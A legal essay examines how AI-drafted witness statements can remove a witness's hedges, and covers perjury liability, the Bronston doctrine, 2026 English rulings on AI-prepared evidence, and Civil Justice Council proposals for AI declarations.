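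Oklahoma's committee comments take a position between California's and Oregon's. In their example, a witness knows that he does not know what car somebody owns but answers "Yes" or "No" anyway. He can face a perjury charge because he should have answered "I do not know", but he has a defence if he can prove that his answer was true.

A lie can still be perjury when the witness hedges it. If the worker knows that Tom was on holiday and swears "I think Tom was there", he has lied about what he thinks. In *People v. Dixon* (Justia), a defendant argued that evidence of contrary facts was not enough to prove perjury because he had phrased his testimony as opinion or belief. The court feared that under such a rule nobody could ever be convicted.

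None of the convictions described in these decisions rested only on a witness swearing, without qualification, to a memory he partly trusted. Bass had invented a doctor's visit. Borba-Cardoso had testified falsely in court, and the two other men in *Yim* had given false information to California's motor vehicle department. The broad statutes may well allow a charge against a witness who swears that something happened "in March" when he is unsure of the month, but these cases do not show that prosecutors bring such charges.

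### Literal truth and *Bronston*

If March was the right month, the worker might say that his statement was literally true and so wasn't perjury. The obvious precedent is *Bronston v. United States* (1973), which concerned testimony that Samuel Bronston, a film producer, gave about his company's bankruptcy. A lawyer asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that the company had had one in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had a personal account.

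The Supreme Court unanimously threw out Bronston's conviction. The federal statute punishes a witness for stating what he does not believe, and Bronston believed what he stated. The Court made the questioner responsible for noticing an evasive answer and asking the question again.

*Bronston* is some help to a witness whose unhedged statement is true, because the misleading part is only implied. "In March I told Dana about the brakes" implies, without stating, that the worker is sure of the month. A court that follows *Bronston* closely should hesitate to punish him for that implication. The Texas court instead treated the implied claim to know as part of what the witness swore.

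But Bronston knew that his answer was true, while the unsure worker doesn't know whether his is. Ikuta limits *Bronston* to answers that are indisputably true but misleading because they don't respond to the question. On her reading, it doesn't protect someone who swears to a fact in complete ignorance and happens to be right.

Other authorities require the statement to be false. The California Supreme Court (1905) reasoned that if a statement was true, the witness could not have known it was false. That is a sound reading of section 118, the basic perjury offence, but section 125 covers people who did not know whether their statements were true. The Ninth Circuit's *24.14 Perjury—Testimony (18 U.S.C. § 1621)* warns judges, in its notes on the federal offence, that whether a literally true statement can support a conviction "requires careful consideration". The law is unsettled enough that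 a lawyer could not promise the worker he was safe from conviction.

*Bronston* also fits written evidence badly. The Court could rely on follow-up questions because the lawyer examining Bronston was free to ask them. Nobody questions a witness while he signs a draft, and if a judge decides the case on paper, nobody may ever challenge the implication that the witness is sure of the month.

### Four versions of the March conversation

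Suppose the worker notices that "around March" has become "in March" in the draft and signs it anyway. If the month is material, he could be guilty of perjury or contempt, depending on whether March is right and what he believed when he signed.

| Provision | Right and sure | Right but unsure | Wrong but sincere | Wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. § 1621 | No | Arguable, if he did not believe it | No | Possible, if he did not believe it |
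| 18 U.S.C. § 1623 | No | No | No | Only if he knew it was false |
| Perjury Act 1911 (affidavit) | No | Arguable, if he did not believe it | No | Possible, if he did not believe it |
| Rule 32.14 (witness statement) | No | No | No | Possible, if he had no honest belief |
| California, sections 118 and 125 | No | Possible, if he knew that he did not know | No | Possible, if he knew that he did not know |
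| Oregon | No | No | No | Only if he knew it was false |

**March is right and he was sure.** He told the truth and believed it, so no provision applies. His certainty may have come partly from telling the story five times, but liability under these laws depends on what he believed when he signed, not on how he came to believe it.

If March is right but the witness was unsure, whether he committed perjury depends on how unsure he was. If he had no idea of the month and picked March because the draft did, he resembles the witnesses who swore to the value of the goods. California and Nevada could treat that as perjury, and it might also be perjury under the federal statute. If he thought March was probably right, a prosecutor would struggle to show that he did not believe it.

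None of these provisions sets a percentage for how certain a witness must be. By the rough calculation from Thompson's diary study, a worker who, 14 weeks later, dates the conversation to mid-March has about a 54% chance of being right about the month. It would be odd to say he believed it was in March if he understood how unreliable his memory was, or to deny that he believed it if he felt 90% sure. A jury would have to decide where belief begins between those two levels of certainty.

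**March is wrong, but he sincerely believed it.** He is like Garoutte's witness, who saw John Smith on Sunday but swore it was Saturday. He is not guilty under any of these provisions, even if checking his calendar would have corrected him. In *State v. Hayes*, Oregon's appeals court reversed a conviction because the state had offered nothing to suggest that the defendant did not sincerely believe his statement, according to the Oregon Legislature's *Oregon Revised Statutes Annotations*.

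**March is wrong and he was unsure.** This is the most dangerous of the four cases. The statement is false, so he can't defend it as literally true, and he kept a doubt he knew about from the court. But § 1623 and the Oregon statute require that he knew it was false, and doubt alone doesn't meet that requirement. Under § 1621 and in England, the question is again whether he believed it enough, and he can at least argue that he thought March was the most likely month.

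In all four versions, "around March" would have protected him, because it would have been true even if the conversation was in late February, and the court would have known he was unsure. Deleting the hedge gains him very little, since Rule 602 does not require him to be certain.

The added year is riskier than the missing "around". The worker had some memory of the month but never mentioned a year. If he can't remember whether it was 2023 or 2024 and signs "2024" anyway, he comes much closer to swearing to something he knows nothing about.

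### If the worker missed the change

The worker may not have noticed that "around" had been removed. He might have read "in March" and taken it for what he had typed, as many people in the experiments did with larger changes to their own statements. In that case, his doubt about the month has no bearing on his guilt, because he thought he was signing his own hedged account and did not knowingly present the month as certain.

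That should defeat a perjury charge under each of these statutes. To act willfully in California, he must make the unqualified statement on purpose, and Garoutte quoted a treatise under which a false oath taken "from inadvertence or mistake" is not perjury. Section 1621 applies only if he willfully swore to something he disbelieved, which he did not do. Rule 32.14 requires the lack of an honest belief, and he honestly believed that the document reflected his memory.

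He could also have noticed the change and misunderstood it. Someone with no legal experience might think that "in March" is just how statements express "around March". He would then not have intended the court to take the exact month as fact, and Garoutte required that intention. A jury might find this explanation harder to accept from a solicitor than from a warehouse worker.

A witness who signs without reading the draft takes a greater risk. He declares every sentence true while knowing that he has checked none of them, which looks like the rash swearing that troubled Fourt in *Bass*. His best defence is that he trusted the assistant to write down what he had told it. That trust is careless, but his belief that the statement is true is still honest, and *Von Tiedeman* treats carelessness in reaching a belief as insufficient for perjury.

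English courts are stricter with people who do not care whether a statement is true. In *Liverpool Victoria Insurance v Zafar* (2019), the Court of Appeal considered a doctor who had changed a medical report at a solicitor's request without caring whether the new version was accurate. It held that making false statements recklessly can be contempt of court and will usually deserve prison. A doctor who writes expert reports for courts has more reason to know better than a worker who drafts a statement with a chatbot. Still, a witness who signs a draft unread because he doesn't care what it says would find it hard to claim that he honestly believed it.

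The worker's message to the assistant would be important evidence in any of these situations. A prosecutor could use "I think it was around March" to help prove that he was unsure of the month. The worker could use it to help show that he had disclosed his doubt and that the software removed it. But the message can't show whether he noticed the change, and the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he did.

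The court could therefore receive a statement that overstates the witness's certainty although nobody has committed a crime, because the worker did not know about the change and the assistant did not swear to it. Criminal law gives a careful witness a reason to keep his hedges, but it does little about hedges removed without his noticing.

The witness's position changes once he notices that "around" is missing. In California, a written declaration is complete for purposes of perjury only when he delivers it to someone else, intending it to be published as true, so he can still correct a signed statement before handing it over. If he notices the error later, a prompt correction may help show that he never meant to mislead anyone, and § 1623 can bar prosecution of a witness who admits a false statement early enough in the same proceeding.

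In England, a witness usually confirms his statement on oath at the start of his evidence at trial. If he has noticed by then that "in March" is more certain than his memory, and he confirms the statement without saying so, he can no longer say that he missed the change.

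## What courts and rule-makers have said about AI-drafted statements

Criminal law does little about hedges that disappear without the witness noticing, so the main safeguard is the rules on preparing statements. England's business courts adopted detailed rules of this kind before chatbots were in common use. In 2026, English judges and their advisers began to address AI drafts directly, but they focused mostly on whose words a statement contained and much less on how certain it sounded.

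### The business courts' rules on memory

Practice Direction 57AC governs trial witness statements in the Business and Property Courts. Its appendix describes memory much as Leggatt did in *Gestmin*, saying that many influences can alter a memory and that the person may be unaware of it. Anyone preparing a statement should therefore avoid, as far as possible, practices that might change what the witness remembers. They should also produce as few drafts as practicable, because repeatedly revisiting a draft "may corrupt rather than improve recollection".

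The appendix also says that, on important disputed facts, the statement should if practicable record, in the witness's own words, how well they remember the matter. It should also state whether documents refreshed their memory, and if so how and when. The worker could write, "I clearly remember telling Dana about the brakes, but I'm not sure which month it was." A judge who read that would know he was unsure of the month even if another paragraph said "in March".

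This duty covers only important disputed facts, and a witness may sign before anyone knows which facts those will be. For example, Tom's presence may seem like a minor detail until he denies being there.

Lawyers have stricter rules: they should ask open questions, avoid leading ones on important disputed matters, and keep a dated record of the interview. The appendix defines a leading question as one that suggests a desired answer, or puts words into the witness's mouth or information into their mind. If the notes leave something out, such as the year, the lawyer should ask a neutral question about it rather than propose content for the witness to approve, amend or reject. A chatbot that supplies the year by writing "In March 2024" does what this rule tells lawyers to avoid, because the worker then only has to approve it.

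The stricter rules do not apply if the party has no lawyer when the witness signs, but the duty to record how well the witness remembers still does, as does the advice about drafts. The witness must also confirm that the statement is in their own words and that nobody "asked or encouraged" them to include anything that is not their own account. A worker who accepted the chatbot's guess about the year might argue that no person encouraged him, but he would struggle to describe "I informed Dana that the forklift brakes were defective" as his own words.

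If a statement breaks the rules, the judge can strike out all or part of it, order a new draft, make the party pay costs, or have the witness give some or all of their main evidence aloud. Oral evidence is the best remedy for a missing hedge, because the judge hears the witness's own "I think" and nobody has to write another draft.

These courts would not normally hear a warehouse worker's dispute with his employer. The White Book, a standard commentary on English civil procedure, covers the civil courts in general. According to the Civil Justice Council, it concludes that the emphasis on the witness's own words "generally appears to preclude any use of generative AI" in drafting statements.

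### The rulings of 2026

In *Godwin v Godwin*, two witnesses said they had used ChatGPT only for presentation, and the court treated their evidence with caution. Their first drafts were missing, so nobody could show whether ChatGPT had made either witness sound more certain, and that question could hardly become a separate issue in the case.

*R v FGD*, a criminal case, concerned preparation for giving evidence. According to *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026), an article by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the Court of Appeal warned that nobody may coach witnesses on the substance of their evidence by any means, including AI, and wanted witnesses "firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare. *UK trial halts over witness' AI use* (So, 2026) describes what appears to be the same case, in which a trial stopped after it emerged that the complainant had prepared with AI-generated documents.

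That warning is about the content of testimony, but preparing for cross-examination can also make witnesses more confident, as it did in the staged-theft experiment. A witness who practised with a chatbot could sound more certain even if no fact in the account changed. Discouraging AI preparation altogether would reduce this risk, but a ban limited to coaching on substance might not.

In *R v Gibson*, decided on 22 September, a police officer tried to use Microsoft Copilot to strengthen a victim personal statement, in which a victim describes how a crime affected them. Jerome Gibson had pleaded guilty to causing grievous bodily harm, threatening someone with a blade and two counts of damaging property. Before sentencing, the officer uploaded the victim's interview transcript and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible". The officer quoted the sentencing guideline,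 told Copilot to make the statement meet the category for higher harm, and asked for something that would make a judge weep.

Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, report that the court called this "deplorable". It said that no officer should ever prepare any witness statement in this way, and that nobody should rely on such a statement in a criminal case. The statement had not increased Gibson's 44-month sentence, because the sentencing judge had recognised it as rhetoric and relied only on a few facts from the victim's own interview, including that Gibson wore a balaclava and that she feared he meant to kill her.

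The officer wanted emotional force, and certainty was not in issue. A judge can often recognise rhetoric by reading it, but "Tom was present" looks like any other sentence in a statement. The judge would need to see the interview transcript to notice that a hedge is missing.

*Gibson* also leaves room for argument about less extreme police use of AI. Dolan and Hill think the court objected to the corruption of the evidence, not to the technology itself, so a force might claim that a neutral prompt is acceptable. A neutral prompt would remove the officer's improper purpose, but the AI could still drop hedges, as models did in experiments by Belem and colleagues when asked for a plain paraphrase. Forces advised to stop using commercial tools until they complete proper assessments could use those assessments to compare the hedges in recorded interviews with those in the resulting statements.

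In the family case *Cornwall Council v M and F*, an independent social worker first said that she had used Copilot to organise information and help with drafting, but explained in court that it had generated the whole of one report from her notes. She had also left some of its comments in her reports, including one describing a version as more likely to withstand cross-examination. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026) reports that the judge saw a sliding scale between help with presentation and AI authorship, and thought that generating an entire report from notes strayed into authorship. The judge gave her evidence no significant weight, partly for that reason and partly because it lacked rigour.

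She was an expert, and experts may give opinions that an ordinary witness may not. But the worker's statement was produced in much the same way, by an assistant that expanded a few lines into a formal document. The comment about cross-examination also bears more directly on certainty than anything in the other three cases, since wording chosen to withstand hostile questions may be firmer or more cautious than the witness's own.

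### Rules in other countries

New South Wales has a stricter rule than England. According to the Civil Justice Council's consultation paper, a practice note from the state's Supreme Court requires every affidavit or witness statement to state that AI was not used to generate its content. In exceptional cases, a party can ask permission to use AI for a document attached to a witness statement. The worker could not truthfully state that AI was not used to generate the assistant's draft, even if he had checked that every sentence was accurate.

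The American rules the Council describes mainly cover filings by lawyers and people representing themselves. The federal court for northern Texas requires anyone filing a brief prepared with generative AI to disclose this on its first page. José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in eastern Pennsylvania, requires anyone who uses generative AI for a complaint, motion, brief "or other paper filed with the Court" to identify the tool, explain how they used it, and mark the parts it generated. They must also certify that they have checked every citation to the law or the case record.

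The phrase "other paper" might be broad enough to include a witness's declaration attached to a motion. If it is, the other side would at least learn under Arteaga's order which sentences came from AI. But the order requires a check of citations, and the worker's statement has none, so his lawyer could comply and still file "Tom was present" without the hedge.

### From "strengthening" to "influenced"

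In its first proposal, in February 2026, the Civil Justice Council suggested a declaration for trial statements prepared with a lawyer's help, stating that AI had not been used to generate the content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence". "Strengthening" describes deleting a hedge, such as changing "I'm pretty sure Tom was there" to "Tom was present", and "diluting" describes the opposite error.

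The proposal did not cover statements for hearings before trial. For those, the Council thought it enough to name the lawyer who took professional responsibility. Yet judges rely on written evidence most often at these hearings, where questioning is also least likely to reveal a missing hedge.

Respondents to the Civil Justice Council's consultation on the use of AI disagreed about witness statements. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Update On Consultation Responses Regarding Use Of AI* (2026), the Council recognised in June that many of the concerns were not new, and was considering whether statements of truth, disclosure of documents and cross-examination already provided enough protection.

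Statements of truth, disclosure and cross-examination provide rather little protection against missing hedges. A statement of truth doesn't prompt the witness to look for doubts that the draft left out. Disclosure helps only if the original message survives and the other side can obtain it. Cross-examination can reveal a doubt only if the witness still has it by then.

The Council published its final report, with 15 recommendations, on 29 October 2026. It wants the civil procedure rules to require a witness of fact to declare that any AI used in preparing the statement "has not generated or influenced its substantive content". Lewis Silkin quotes the definitions, under which generating means "the production or modification of substantive content by an AI tool", whether or not anyone intended it, and influencing means affecting the content's "selection, analysis, development or evaluation"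 without producing it. The report also likens using AI in these ways to coaching a witness.

The final version is broader than February's in several ways. The witness makes the declaration, although he may need his lawyers to tell him how they prepared the text. The declaration applies whether or not the party has a lawyer, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026). The recommendation is not limited to trials, and it exempts only statements that lawyers prepare and sign themselves for procedural or interim purposes. As worded, however, it applies to witness statements and might not cover affidavits.

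The biggest change in the October wording is that it concerns the result of using AI rather than the purpose. February's declaration was that AI had not been used "for the purposes of" generating content, and the paper treated spelling and grammar correction as harmless administrative uses. The witnesses in *Godwin* might have been able to sign that truthfully, if presentation really was their only purpose. Under the October wording, their purpose would not matter. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reports that the working group stressed its focus on the result of using AI, not on the tool. This focus fits Abdulhai and colleagues' observation that Claude Haiku removed the word "perhaps" when it edited an essay for grammar.

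### One deleted "I think"

The final wording may not cover every missing hedge. Changing "around March" to "in March" alters the claim, so it must count as modifying substantive content. But deleting "I think" from "I think Tom was there" counts only if the witness's degree of certainty is part of the substance.

Removing a hedge probably changes the substance of a statement as well as its style. The business courts already want statements to record how well a witness remembers important disputed matters, which suggests that they see this as more than a matter of style. Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to turn notes about a failed software project into a polished account. It lists, among the risks, that the assistant might "strengthen causal language". Changing "may have caused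 the failure" to "caused the failure" is much like deleting "I think", because the events stay the same but the writer commits more strongly to the explanation.

One could object to this reading because the final recommendation does not include the word "strengthening". A witness who let an assistant delete "I think" might say he had accepted a stylistic edit, and he could be right if the phrase was only a habit of speech.

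| What the assistant does | Caught by the February wording? | Caught by the October wording? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds "2024" | Yes, as embellishing | Yes, as generating |
| Changes "around March" to "in March" | Yes, as strengthening | Yes, as modifying |
| Deletes "I think" or "I'm pretty sure" | Yes, as strengthening | Yes, if certainty is substantive content |
| Changes "said" to "stated" | Yes, as rephrasing | Probably not, unless the meaning changes |
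| Advises the worker to leave Tom out | Unclear | Yes, as influencing selection |
| Asks "How sure are you that Tom was there?" | Probably not | Possibly, as influencing development |

The last row of the table is a problem. Asking the worker how sure he is may be the best way to find out whether his hedge is a habit or a real doubt. A lawyer could ask this without difficulty, but if the assistant asks and the answer goes into the statement, the assistant has arguably affected how the evidence developed, and the worker might not be able to sign the declaration.

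The Council recommends that the rules identify the activities that can influence content. The rules could state that a change in the witness's certainty is a modification, and could allow neutral questions that the witness answers in their own words.

### Scope, cost and enforcement

Pinsent Masons' *Consultation opens over AI use in English litigation* reports that lawyers were already asking for precision when the consultation opened. Lewis Silkin's main objection to the final version is that "influenced" could cover too much, including using AI to analyse interview transcripts or put raw evidence in chronological order. Parties might then argue about whether a particular use had influenced a statement, or avoid tools that would have saved money.

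Even sorting events by date can affect certainty. If the worker dates one event to "around March" and also describes a safety meeting on 14 March, a tool that builds a chronology has to put one before the other. The finished statement could imply an order that he doesn't remember. A rule that exempted all sorting would miss this, so it would be better to exempt sorting only where the order comes from the witness or from dated documents.

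The Council tried to avoid one kind of dispute by declining to define AI. According to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026), some respondents had warned that rules based on categories of tool would lead to costly side arguments over which category a product belonged to. Judging a tool by its effect avoids that argument, but the other side needs something to compare the draft with to prove the effect. The February paper acknowledged that statements prepared with AI could mislead unless someone was required to keep the interview notes or recordings. A declaration alone would not have produced the missing drafts in *Godwin*.

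A witness may also sign a false declaration in good faith. He has to confirm that the AI did not change his evidence, even unintentionally, and people often miss changes to their own statements. An honest mistake would not be contempt, but the court would be formally assured that the words were his when they were not. Lewis Silkin advises keeping the underlying records and being able to explain how any AI tool was used. A witness who has the original account can at least compare it with the draft before signing.

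The Civil Justice Council noted in February that people without lawyers might ignore a declaration. In a report on generative AI from Michigan Courts (2024), one co-chair was sceptical of disclosure requirements because they are hard to enforce and because AI is already part of many tools that lawyers and courts use.

The declaration would be hardest on those people. The worker asked an assistant to write his statement, so he could not truthfully declare that AI had not generated its content. He would have to write the statement himself, and it might be clumsy but would probably contain his hedges. Litigants in person were outside the working group's remit, but the Council has recommended that it and the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which drafts the rules, urgently consider guidance for them.

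The rules on translation protect better against lost hedges. A party who files a statement in a foreign language must also file a translation, and the Council wants the rules to make clear that a human translator must certify it even if AI helped to produce it. The court therefore has both the witness's own words and the translation, so if the translation of a Polish witness's statement omits "I think", anyone who reads Polish can find the omission. No similar rule requires the worker to file his first message with the draft the assistant made from it.

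As of 23 November 2026, none of the recommendations was in force. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee still had to consider them, and Gowling WLG thought changes might come in time for the April update to the rules. Until then, an English witness who signs an AI draft outside the business courts does not have to make any declaration about AI. The main protection for his hedges is the requirement that a statement be in his own words "if practicable".

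## What level of certainty a drafter may attribute to a witness

Copying the witness's own words is the simplest way to decide how certain a statement should sound, but it is not always right. The worker may say "I think" only out of habit, or he may type his message and then find a document that settles his doubt. A drafter could follow at least four other standards, which would produce different statements from the same conversation.

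### Five standards and their best arguments

An exact-words standard requires the drafter to keep every hedge the witness used and add none, so the drafter never has to guess what is in the witness's mind. *The Fundamentals of Ethical Preparation of Deposition Witnesses* (2009), an American law review article, accepts that a lawyer is always ethically safe in letting witnesses use the words that first come to them, but argues that lawyers owe their clients more.

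The drafter could instead record how sure the witness is when he signs, whatever phrase he used earlier. The statement is evidence he gives at the time of signing. Whether he committed perjury depends on what he believed then, and a lawyer who questions him at a hearing will want to know how sure he is that day. To follow this standard, the drafter usually has to ask the witness how sure he is.

Another option is the witness's initial confidence, before he had told anyone the story or seen their reactions. In the lineup research, confidence at a properly run first test predicted accuracy better than confidence that had grown since. A drafter who wants to give the court the most informative measure of the witness's confidence would therefore use the earliest one.

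A drafter could also ignore how sure the witness feels and express only as much certainty as the evidence warrants, given any documents, the time that has passed and how well people usually remember such details. The judge wants to know how likely it is that Tom was there. The worker's feeling of certainty helps the judge only if it is a good guide to the facts.

The most permissive standard, adoption, lets the drafter use any level of certainty that the witness will sign. It leaves the witness in charge of his own evidence. He knows his memory better than the drafter does, he can strike out any sentence he dislikes, and he faces the penalty if the statement is a lie. People also sign leases and contracts that somebody else wrote, and the terms still count as theirs.

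### Six test cases

The standards often agree, so the useful cases are those in which they don't. Suppose the worker is in one of these situations:

- He says "I think I told her in the loading bay". When the drafter asks, he says he is certain and just talks that way.
- He says "around March", then finds a calendar entry for 11 March that reads "told Dana re brakes".
- On the evening of the conversation he texted his wife "think Tom heard". After months of retelling, he tells the assistant "Tom was there" and has no doubt about it.
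- He is unsure about Tom, reads a draft that reflects this, and types "take out the maybes".
- He speaks limited English and says "March" because he doesn't know how to say "roughly".
- He says "I told Dana about the brakes" and is sure of it, but the draft reads "I believe I told Dana about the brakes".

The table shows what each standard would put in the statement.

| Case | Exact words | Confidence when signing | Initial confidence | Warranted confidence | Adoption |
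|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "I think" | "I think" stays | Flat | Flat, if he was sure from the start | Depends on the other evidence | Either |
| Calendar entry | "Around March" | 11 March | "Around March" | 11 March | Either |
| Certain after retelling | Flat | Flat | "I think" | Probably hedged | Flat |
| "Take out the maybes" | All hedges stay | Real doubts stay | Doubts he had at first stay | Doubts the evidence supports stay | All hedges go |
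| Limited English | "March" | "Around March" | "Around March", if he was unsure then | "Around March" | Whatever he signs |
| Added doubt | Flat | Flat | Flat, if he was sure from the start | May keep the doubt | "I believe", if he signs it |

The exact-words standard works badly for the worker who says "I think" out of habit, because it makes him sound unsure of something he is sure of. It also works badly for the witness with limited English. A drafter who recorded how sure each witness was when he signed would get both cases right, but someone would have to ask them first, and ask the second witness in a language he speaks well.

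A statement may need to give the reason for a witness's certainty as well as its level, as with the calendar entry. "On 11 March I told Dana about the brakes" is accurate if the entry is, but it reads as if he remembers the date. "I know the date from an entry in my calendar, and do not remember it independently" is just as firm and lets the employer's lawyer know what to inspect. The entry's wording also matters, because "tell Dana re brakes" might record only that he planned to tell her.

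The hardest case is the witness who has become certain after retelling. He no longer hedges and he feels certain, so a careful drafter who follows either of those standards will reproduce any inflation in his confidence. Writing "I think Tom was there" would reflect his initial confidence but misreport his present state of mind, and he might reasonably refuse to sign it. Usually nobody recorded his initial confidence. If the text message survives, the statement can include both facts: "I am now certain that Tom was there. That evening I wrote to my wife that I thought he had heard." The judge can then decide how much weight to give the later certainty.

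Using warranted confidence as the standard puts the drafter's undisclosed opinion into the witness's statement, even though it sounds like the most accurate standard. A drafter who knew the research on how people date past events might change "in March" to "probably in March" for a worker who felt certain of the month. The worker would then be swearing to the drafter's opinion of his memory. A judge who already allows for overconfident witnesses would also discount the date a second time, without knowing that the drafter had done so. It is better for the drafter to record why the worker thinks it was March and let the court decide how much weight to give it.

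Relying on adoption gives the drafter no guidance in most of the cases, because any version the witness signs is acceptable. In the last case, it lets a drafting error create doubt about the central fact in dispute. It is most dangerous for the witness with limited English, who may sign because he has misunderstood the sentence.

The witness's confidence when signing is therefore the best of the five standards, on two conditions. The drafter should ask how certain he is before showing him a draft, because a draft can influence his answer. If his certainty rests on a document or is known to have grown, the drafter should also state where it comes from. His first words are still worth keeping to check his answer against. This standard stops the drafter from adding to confidence inflation but cannot remove it.

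### The case for deleting hedges anyway

A busy drafter might argue that hedges can be deleted because most are filler, the witness will review the draft and restore any that matter, and cross-examination will expose whatever he misses. If all three claims are true, deleting hedges does little harm and makes the statement easier to read.

The first premise is true of some witnesses. Drafters also have to cut irrelevant material, and an ethics column in Washington Lawyer (2014) gives an invented example. Ellen Eyewitness saw a car accident and says the details were easy to remember because they matched what the planets had led her to expect. According to the column, the injured driver's lawyer, who wants her to testify, may ask her to leave out the astrology because it is irrelevant and her account rests on what she saw.

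The advice is sensible if Ellen's account rests only on what she saw. But she has also explained why she is so sure, and her explanation is worrying, because a person who expected a particular accident may remember the one she expected. Words that seem unnecessary can be the only clue to where a witness's certainty comes from. "I think" can be such a clue too. It is sometimes filler, but a drafter can't infer from this that it is filler in front of Tom's name. In the experiments on accounts of events, hedged statements were wrong more often than unhedged ones.

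The second premise, the argument from adoption, relies on witnesses to review their statements, but they often fail to notice changes. Even if the worker reviewed his statement perfectly, signing it couldn't make him sure about Tom. Signing a lease makes its terms binding whatever the tenant thought of them beforehand, but a witness statement describes a memory that the worker either has or doesn't have. If the description is wrong, his acceptance of it only gives the court someone to blame.

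American courts do not always treat a client's approval as enough either. In *Patsy's Brand v. I.O.B. Realty*, a federal court in New York penalised a law firm for letting a client submit a false affidavit. The client insisted the affidavit was true, but the court thought no reasonable lawyer would have believed it, given the other evidence the firm had. The American Bar Association's opinion on witness preparation, discussed below, cites the case.

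The third premise depends on cross-examination taking place. Many sworn statements never face it, because a judge decides on paper or the parties settle. Steele, an Australian barrister, points out in *The ethics and practice of witness preparations* that a credible and damaging statement may persuade the other side to settle. False certainty that makes a statement more convincing may therefore also make cross-examination less likely.

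Even when a witness is cross-examined, the questioner may not know what to look for. Flowers notes in *Witness Preparation* that lawyers prepare witnesses in private and that cross-examination may not expose what happened. Steele adds that Australian privilege, which lets a party keep certain legal communications secret, covers interview notes and earlier drafts. The opponent sees "Tom was present" and has no reason to suspect that an earlier version contained "I'm pretty sure".

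The second and third premises can also fail together. If the worker overlooks the missing hedge and the draft makes him surer, he will be certain by the time anyone questions him. Even without that effect, cross-examination may recover little. Suppose witnesses overlook 60 of every 100 wrongly deleted doubts, one statement in five reaches cross-examination, and questioning brings out half of the overlooked doubts in those statements. Cross-examination would then recover only six of the 60. These numbers are invented, but almost any others would give a similar result if few statements reach cross-examination.

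### What American lawyers may suggest

American legal ethics gives lawyers considerable freedom to suggest words. The American Bar Association's *The Ethics of Witness Preparation* (Formal Opinion 508, 2023) allows a lawyer to suggest a choice of words "to make the witness's meaning clear". It also allows a lawyer to go through documents with a witness, explore the witness's account in light of other testimony, and tell the witness not to guess. The opinion interprets model rules, so each state's own rules take priority. The Minnesota Office of Lawyers Professional Responsibility's *Drawing the line on ethical witness preparation* repeats the list and recommends it as a roadmap.

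A lawyer who relies on this permission to make the meaning clear has to know whether a hedge expresses doubt. Deleting "I think" makes the worker's meaning clearer if he is sure and says it out of habit, but deleting "I'm pretty sure" when he doubts that Tom was there makes his meaning less clear, even if the sentence reads better.

The opinion also bars a lawyer who suggests words from helping a witness testify falsely about a material fact. It takes this limit from the *Restatement of the Law Governing Lawyers*, an influential summary of the field. A similar limit applies to adding doubt. A lawyer may tell a witness that "I do not recall" is an acceptable answer if it is true, but may not say "The less you recall the better", because that encourages the witness to lie about what he remembers.

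The District of Columbia's position is older and stricter in one respect. Under the holding of its Opinion 79 (1979), quoted in the D.C. Bar's *Ethics Opinion 234*, a lawyer may suggest the substance of testimony as well as its language, but may not help prepare testimony that he or she "knows, or ought to know, is false or misleading". The D.C. Bar's *Legal Ethics Opinions 2-209* warns that opinions of that age interpret a code the District replaced in 1991, though they generally still offer some guidance. The Bar relied on the holding again in 1993, and the 2014 column quotes it as current advice.

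The word "misleading" matters for hedges because "Tom was present" may be true and still mislead the court about how sure the worker is. A lawyer who looked only for false statements might see no problem with it. "Ought to know" matters too, because a lawyer who has read the worker's message can hardly claim to be unaware of the doubt in it.

*The Fundamentals of Ethical Preparation of Deposition Witnesses* reaches a similar result without relying on the word "misleading". Its list of ways to lie about a memory includes a witness who "does not remember with the certainty with which he says he remembers". On this view, certainty is part of the testimony, and a lawyer who knows that the witness is overstating it has to correct the record.

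The article also considers a witness who sincerely believes the exaggerated version. In an asbestos case, a worker usually has to show that he inhaled fibres from a particular company's product, but he may have had no reason to notice the labels at the time. If his lawyer uses suggestive methods to persuade him that he remembers them, he isn't lying when he testifies, but the lawyer has still broken the rules. According to *Lawyers' Duty of Candor and the Problem of False Testimony*, testimony can be false under the model rules even if the witness is only mistaken, and it need not be material. The rules can therefore apply to a lawyer who deletes a witness's doubt, even if the witness missed the deletion and so committed no crime.

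The difficult cases are those where the lawyer never meant to deceive anyone. *The Ethics of Witness Coaching* (Wydick, 1995) defines coaching as conduct by a lawyer that alters a witness's story, and the 2009 article describes Wydick's three grades of coaching. In Grade One, the lawyer openly asks for testimony she knows is false, for example by telling an eyewitness that it would help if the distance had been under 100 yards. In Grade Two, she makes the same kind of request implicitly. Saying "Judges don't like 'maybe'" could be an example if she knows that the witness has real doubts. In Grade Three, she does not knowingly induce a falsehood, but talking to her still changes the witness's story.

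A lawyer who writes "Tom was present" because statements are usually worded that way would fall into Wydick's Grade Three. Wydick thought this did not break the rules, because the lawyer doesn't know that the testimony is false. The 2009 article disagrees and holds lawyers responsible for what they reasonably should know. Flowers reports a related criticism, that a rule against "knowing" falsehood encourages lawyers to stay ignorant. Under such a rule, a lawyer who never asks how sure the worker is has an easier defence than one who asks and learns that the worker has doubts.

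Courts have not settled how far a lawyer may script truthful testimony, according to the ABA opinion. In *Resolution Trust v. Bright* (1993), a trial judge disbarred two lawyers for pressing a witness hard about the wording of an affidavit. The appeal court held that the disbarment was an abuse of discretion because there was no evidence of bad faith or false testimony. It distinguished asking a witness to swear to known falsehoods from drafting an affidavit that includes statements the lawyers had not yet discussed with the witness. The lawyers had told the witness to read the affidavit carefully before signing.

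A federal trial court in California was less tolerant in *United States v. Welton* (2009). The court called it unacceptable, particularly for a prosecutor, to direct a witness to use or avoid particular words, though it found no evidence that the witness had testified falsely. Clifford Law Offices' *Lawyers, ethics and testimony* describes *Ibarra*, in which a court asked whether suggested terms merely repackaged earlier testimony, "neither adding nor subtracting anything substantive". Removing a witness's real doubt would fail that test because it subtracts something substantive, even though every remaining word came from the witness.

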